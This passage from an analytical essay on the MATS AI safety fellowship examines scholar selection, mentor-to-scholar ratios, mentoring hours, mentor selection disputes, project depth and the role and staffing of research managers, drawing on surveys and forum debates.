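Lermen wanted MATS to select directly for understanding of AI safety. He proposed a test, without internet access, on basic questions such as why an AI trained by trial and error might start to seek power, or why training might give it strange and unpredictable preferences. He also thought MATS should state plainly on its website that AI could kill everyone, to put off people who mainly want a line on their CV. In a longer version of his argument, he wrote that someone who understands AI safety well but has no technical skill is worth more to the field than a skilled person who doesn't understand it.

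One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that alignment research now needs more engineering skill because AI systems have become more complex. The commenter added that someone can build useful research tools without believing in existential risk. Others replied that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time, and that ideas likely to solve alignment are still scarce. In another reply, a commenter defended selecting for motivation, arguing that MATS has no control over what alumni do later, so people who don't care about the risk will tend to take the best-paid work, which is probably making AI more powerful.

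The first commenter then partly conceded, writing that mentors should have a large say in whom they admit but may think mainly about finishing the current project. The commenter suggested that MATS could balance this by looking for people who will reduce the risk over a whole career, but still thought applicants could easily prepare for Lermen's questions. That is a serious weakness if the lemons argument is right, because status-seekers could learn what to say from a published test of concern about AI.

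Kidd approaches this question by dividing workers into three types, which he and his colleagues developed after surveying 31 leaders and hiring managers at AI safety organisations. "Iterators" are good at carrying out research, usually by running and refining experiments. "Connectors" are stronger on theory and new research directions. "Amplifiers" manage people and projects and have enough technical knowledge to follow the work. Kidd says MATS mainly produces Iterators. Connectors make up a smaller share of each cohort than they used to, but he believes their number has generally grown with the programme.

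Kidd also expects demand for the types to change. As AI takes over more of what Iterators do, mentors may start to value strategic knowledge again, and Connectors may become more useful once AI agents can help test their theories. Growing organisations will also need more Amplifiers. Habryka doubted that the types were real, and thought that a programme serving as a hiring pipeline would always face pressure to supply "line-worker talent", because large organisations hire far more line workers than leaders. If Kidd is right about AI, a programme that selects mainly for execution is training people for the work that AI will take over first.

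MATS's admissions have moved only partly in that direction. The Winter 2027 assessments include research taste, but MATS lists no test of what applicants know about alignment. The Summer 2026 round included a theory-of-change score. *MATS fellow selection* calls that score a cheap and effective screen and recommends keeping it, but not trusting it blindly. It also recommends dropping the CodeSignal test or giving it less weight.

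Better selection may not change the scholars much. In the three cohorts from Winter 2024-25 to Winter 2026, the information in applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. The Summer 2026 scholars, whom MATS chose with the new central review, had no ratings yet when the analyses were published in May 2026.

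## Have mentoring and management kept up with the larger cohorts?

In the programme's early days, a forum commenter asked a MATS organiser whether a similar programme could start elsewhere, such as at MIT. The organiser replied that only one of the two would survive, because only about 15 people could do this kind of mentoring. Another commenter suspected that the pool was larger, because many researchers with moderate experience could take on students, much as graduate students supervise undergraduates.

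MATS has since found far more than 15 mentors. Their number has grown faster than the number of scholars, so each mentor has fewer scholars on average:

| Cohort | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 1.2 (planned) |

The winter ratio is uncertain because Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. With 23 mentors, the ratio would be 2.7 scholars per mentor.

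The trend is evidence against the simplest worry about growth, that a fixed group of mentors would spread its time over more and more scholars. But the averages don't account for how many hours a week each mentor gives or how experienced each mentor is. They also hide large differences between streams. In Winter 2023-24, for example, Nanda alone took 10 of the 63 scholars.

Co-mentored projects make the ratio of scholars to mentors harder to interpret. Researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations share one application form in what MATS calls the "megastream". The person who pitched a project is its primary mentor, but some projects also have co-mentors, who may be as involved as the primary mentor or may only come to meetings when needed. Two scholars with a primary mentor and two co-mentors would lower the average number of scholars per mentor, even if the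 co-mentors rarely came to meetings.

The ratio also leaves out scholars in the extension, who still need some of their mentors' time. If MATS ran three cohorts of 120 a year, as Kidd hoped, and three quarters of the scholars stayed for another six months, about 135 people would be in the extension at any time, more than in a new cohort.

### Time with a mentor

MATS promises scholars an hour a week with their mentor, but the amount and format of that time can vary. For Summer 2026, one interpretability mentor offered a weekly hour in a group, with extra meetings when scholars needed them. A theory mentor offered an hour alone with each scholar and a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week with a mentor was not uncommon.

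In Winter 2023-24, scholars reported a median of 2 hours and an average of 3 hours of contact with their mentor each week. At 3.2 scholars per mentor, that average would have required up to about nine and a half hours a week from each mentor, or less if scholars met the mentor together. With 1.2 scholars, a mentor could provide the same contact in under four hours. Scholars in the larger cohorts could therefore be getting as much attention as before, even if each mentor spends much less time mentoring. MATS would need to publish newer figures on contact hours to show whether this is the case.

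Former scholars confirm that a mentor's time matters. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, up to Summer 2023, and published the results that September. It received 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Among respondents, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience.

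The survey covers only cohorts of up to about 60 scholars, and alumni who liked the programme may have been more likely to reply. Still, it identifies the main risk in recruiting mentors quickly, that more of them will be inexperienced. The high rating for peers could favour growth, because a larger cohort offers more people to learn from. That benefit would shrink if Habryka is right that the typical scholar has become weaker.

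The following winter's cohort is somewhat reassuring about new mentors. Rocket and colleagues report that 16 of its 23 mentors were new, yet scholars rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. Scholars mostly complained about mentors who were too distant. One scholar with a remote mentor had only a 20-to-30-minute meeting each week near the end and got almost no help with the project in between. Another praised a mentor who read updates daily and sent new ideas several times a week.

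Scholars also seem as happy with MATS as they were in Winter 2023-24. In January 2026, MATS reported an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for its latest programme. The Winter 2023-24 scholars had given 9.2 when asked how likely they were to recommend MATS. But the two questions differ, and both cover the whole experience, including the housing, the office and the company of others, so mentoring could have become somewhat worse without changing the overall rating.

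### Betting on new mentors

Kidd's favourite example of a successful new mentor is Nanda. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reminded him that he had relatively few papers and no significant experience of mentoring or field-building when MATS first approached him. Nanda has now worked with about 60 scholars. Kidd considers him one of the most impactful mentors and researchers in AI safety, and wrote that he would take the same bet again.

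The example shows that a strict requirement for experience would have excluded one of MATS's best mentors. But Kidd picked it after seeing the result, so it isn't evidence of how often inexperienced mentors succeed. A fairer test would compare scholars' ratings of all first-time mentors with their ratings of returning ones.

New mentors can also improve with practice. Those in Winter 2023-24 estimated that taking part had made them 18% better at mentoring on average. One thought the experience had made them ready to supervise more people three to six months sooner, and planned to take two or three interns at another research centre that summer instead of one or two. If these estimates are right, expanding the program adds some of the mentoring capacity that larger cohorts need.

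But mentoring takes researchers away from their own work. In the same cohort, 74% of the mentors who replied said it had taken time away from projects they were already pursuing. When MATS asked what they would give up to take one more scholar, 95% named progress on their own projects and 20% named time with their other scholars. With 100 mentors, MATS is using a little time from each of many established researchers. This is worthwhile only if the scholars' work, during the program or later, adds more than the mentors would have achieved alone.

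### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS's executives originally chose the mentors. They considered how much a research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and how much experience the mentor had. They also considered whether an unusual agenda might open up a new approach, what the mentor would do without MATS, and how the choice would affect the wider field. In early 2024, MATS planned an advisory board of senior researchers to improve these decisions and make itself accountable to more people. It now uses an expert committee for that purpose.

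Mentor selection has become much more competitive. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for Summer 2022, about half (57 of 115) for Summer 2025, and 27% for Winter 2026. As with scholars, a lower acceptance rate means better mentors only if the committee can tell which applicants are better.

The acceptance rate for mentors probably went back up for Summer 2026. MATS had over 50 mentors in Winter 2026, so an acceptance rate of 27% implies at least 185 applicants. If applications kept growing 2.2-fold a year, as Kidd said they were, they would have risen by about half in the six months before the summer round. MATS planned to nearly double the number of mentors over the same period, so it would have accepted roughly 35% of applicants. That would be less selective than in the winter but more selective than in the previous summer.

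Kidd calls the mentors MATS chooses for variety "diversity picks". Rocket and colleagues compare choosing them to building a portfolio, where another mentor adds less if several others already work on the same problem, and more if the new agenda could succeed where theirs fail. Rocket and colleagues also worried that favouring one style of research could steer the whole field, since MATS had about 60 scholars when the field had about 500 technical researchers.

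### The mentors MATS dropped

Jeremy had warned in the 2025 discussion that recruits drift towards easy problems. He later made the same criticism of MATS, writing that it had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones.

Kidd replied that Jeremy meant two mentors. He said both did important research and that dropping them had been a tough decision. MATS had consulted its selection committee, which included experts in the mentors' field, and had considered feedback from the mentors' former scholars. One mentor, he said, seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. He added that both had received a lot of support from PIBBSS, a smaller fellowship that funds more exploratory research, and that he had offered to help them hire.

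Jeremy confirmed that Kidd had identified the right people and admitted that he didn't know the details. He had already added a note to his comment calling it "a very low effort criticism without argument". But he did not withdraw his view of the research. He thought most of the alignment field was working on the wrong things, and that Kidd had a responsibility to do better than the field and could not meet it by deferring to a committee. He credited Kidd for his willingness to defend the research choices themselves.

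The claim that MATS removed a whole class of mentors therefore looks wrong, unless Jeremy thought hardly anyone else at MATS had been working on real problems. MATS still had a theory track in Summer 2026, with mentors working on the foundations of trustworthy AI and on mathematical explanations of neural networks. Kidd conceded that choosing the committee "necessarily entails some bias" and invited nominations. A committee drawn from the field can tell strong mentors from weak ones, but it would have trouble noticing a mistake made by the whole field.

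John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that many people choose areas such as oversight, control and evaluations because they are easier than foundational theory, so a programme that concentrates on them will attract more mediocre researchers. He said the participants at PIBBSS seemed the most competent of those he had met. He based this comparison mainly on how smart people seemed when he talked to them or watched them present. Kidd denied that these areas are easier at the frontier and thought they attracted more funding because of funders' worldviews and the clarity of the work. He also pointed out that PIBBSS had 12 fellows when MATS had 90 scholars.

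### Short projects and the research mix

The mentor who found most posters "shallow" in 2025 accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but was disappointed that so few of the projects seemed to be heading in that direction. In 2017, the mentor had spent a three-month internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. The mentor wrote some blog posts during that time but nothing that would impress an employer, and believed the internship had led to deeper thinking later.

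An applicant who was new to AI described the same problem. They wanted to spend the programme thinking, writing and being challenged until they arrived at a worthwhile thesis, but most mentors seemed to want someone to test a very specific hypothesis.

Scholars have strong reasons to choose a project they can publish. At the end of Winter 2023-24, more than 60% of them named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most common obstacle. That share had fallen during the programme, whereas it had risen the summer before. Rocket and colleagues thought this was because scholars had focused more deliberately on publishable work and changed direction less often. They presented these changes as progress, but critics of shallow projects would also predict them.

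Ten weeks is short even for ordinary projects. Far fewer mentors than expected found that the winter programme had advanced their own research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to the high hopes of first-time mentors.

None of this depends much on cohort size, since a programme with 30 scholars would have the same deadline. MATS has also given scholars more time as it has grown. The main programme lasted only 8 weeks in Summer 2023, and most scholars now stay on for the extension. Kidd has said he would like some researchers to have one or two years to explore without constantly applying for grants. The move to three cohorts a year slightly offsets the increase in time, because the autumn programme is shorter than the others.

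Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu", because they reflect what senior researchers think newcomers should learn to do. MATS now spreads these bets more widely. In Winter 2023-24, 52% of scholars' presentations involved interpretability, and MATS later decided that it had too much of one branch of interpretability. At the Winter 2026 symposium, 31% of the posters were on interpretability and 24% were on oversight and control. The categories may not match exactly, but the shift is large and in the direction MATS intended. It doesn't resolve the complaint about depth, since a study of AI control can be as shallow as one of interpretability.

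### What research managers do

MATS relies on research managers to make better use of mentors' time. It used to offer scholars optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers, but the coaches rarely spoke to the mentors. In autumn 2023, it tried a different system with the scholars mentored by Ethan Perez. A staff member met each scholar every week to ask about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, who then received a written summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS extended the system to most of the programme.

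Research managers can also find problems that mentors miss. Mentors help decide who continues to the extension, so scholars may be reluctant to tell them that a project is going badly. One mentor said the research manager had spotted small doubts and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later, if at all.

Rocket and colleagues asked both groups what the service was worth in Winter 2023-24:

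| Measure | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Median value, as an equivalent grant | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Median increase in what they accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Median productive hours gained | 10 | 4 |

The last two rows are somewhat inconsistent. Ten extra hours is only 2.5% of a scholar's 400 working hours over ten weeks, though good advice could also help people get more done in the same time. These figures are rough guesses by people who liked the service. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would probably have given them better support in place of the service.

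The clearest complaint was about research managers' expertise. Among mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. That may have been only about six people, but MATS responded by making research experience a key factor in hiring.

### Has the staff kept pace?

In early 2024, MATS expected to hire three or four more research managers for the next cohort. In November 2026, it listed 28 research managers among about 70 staff, or roughly one for every four scholars in a cohort of 120. If the same managers also looked after 90 scholars in the extension, each would have seven or eight scholars. Either workload seems reasonable for a job centered on weekly meetings, though new managers need time to learn it.

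The research managers now have considerable research experience, but much of it is in other fields. At least 11 of the 28 have doctorates, in subjects including neuroscience, nanotechnology and machine learning. One is a former MATS scholar, and another has worked on AI control and on tests for dangerous biological knowledge. Others have been an actuary, a diplomat and a data analyst for a baseball team. Managers with these backgrounds may be very good at keeping a project on schedule, but many would be less able to tell a scholar that the project is not worth doing.

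Habryka's main criticism of how MATS is run was that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher or even attempts the kind of work the programme is meant to cultivate, which he argued makes it much harder for them to steer it. Kidd replied by defending other organisations that Habryka had criticised, but did not address this point. MATS partly addresses the problem by relying on the judgement of outside experts, through its mentors and selection committee. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, also sits on its board. But outside experts see the programme only occasionally, and the staff still have to make decisions about it every day.

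Hiring stronger researchers may be difficult. A commenter who leads Redwood Research told Kidd that many people in AI safety undervalue work that helps others do research, which makes MATS less prestigious and gives it "more trouble hiring than I'd like". In November 2026, MATS had an interim head of growth and an interim scientific director, a former research manager with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Temporary appointments are common in a growing organisation, but a permanent scientific director with a strong record in AI safety would partly answer Habryka's criticism.

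MATS's published accounts describe no breakdown in mentoring or management caused by growth, and its critics in the 2025 discussion did not point to one. This is weak reassurance, because MATS has little reason to publicise its failures and the critics were mostly arguing about research and recruitment. The new calendar will be a harder test, because mentors were choosing scholars for Winter 2027 while the first autumn cohort was still at work, and staff have less than seven weeks between programmes.
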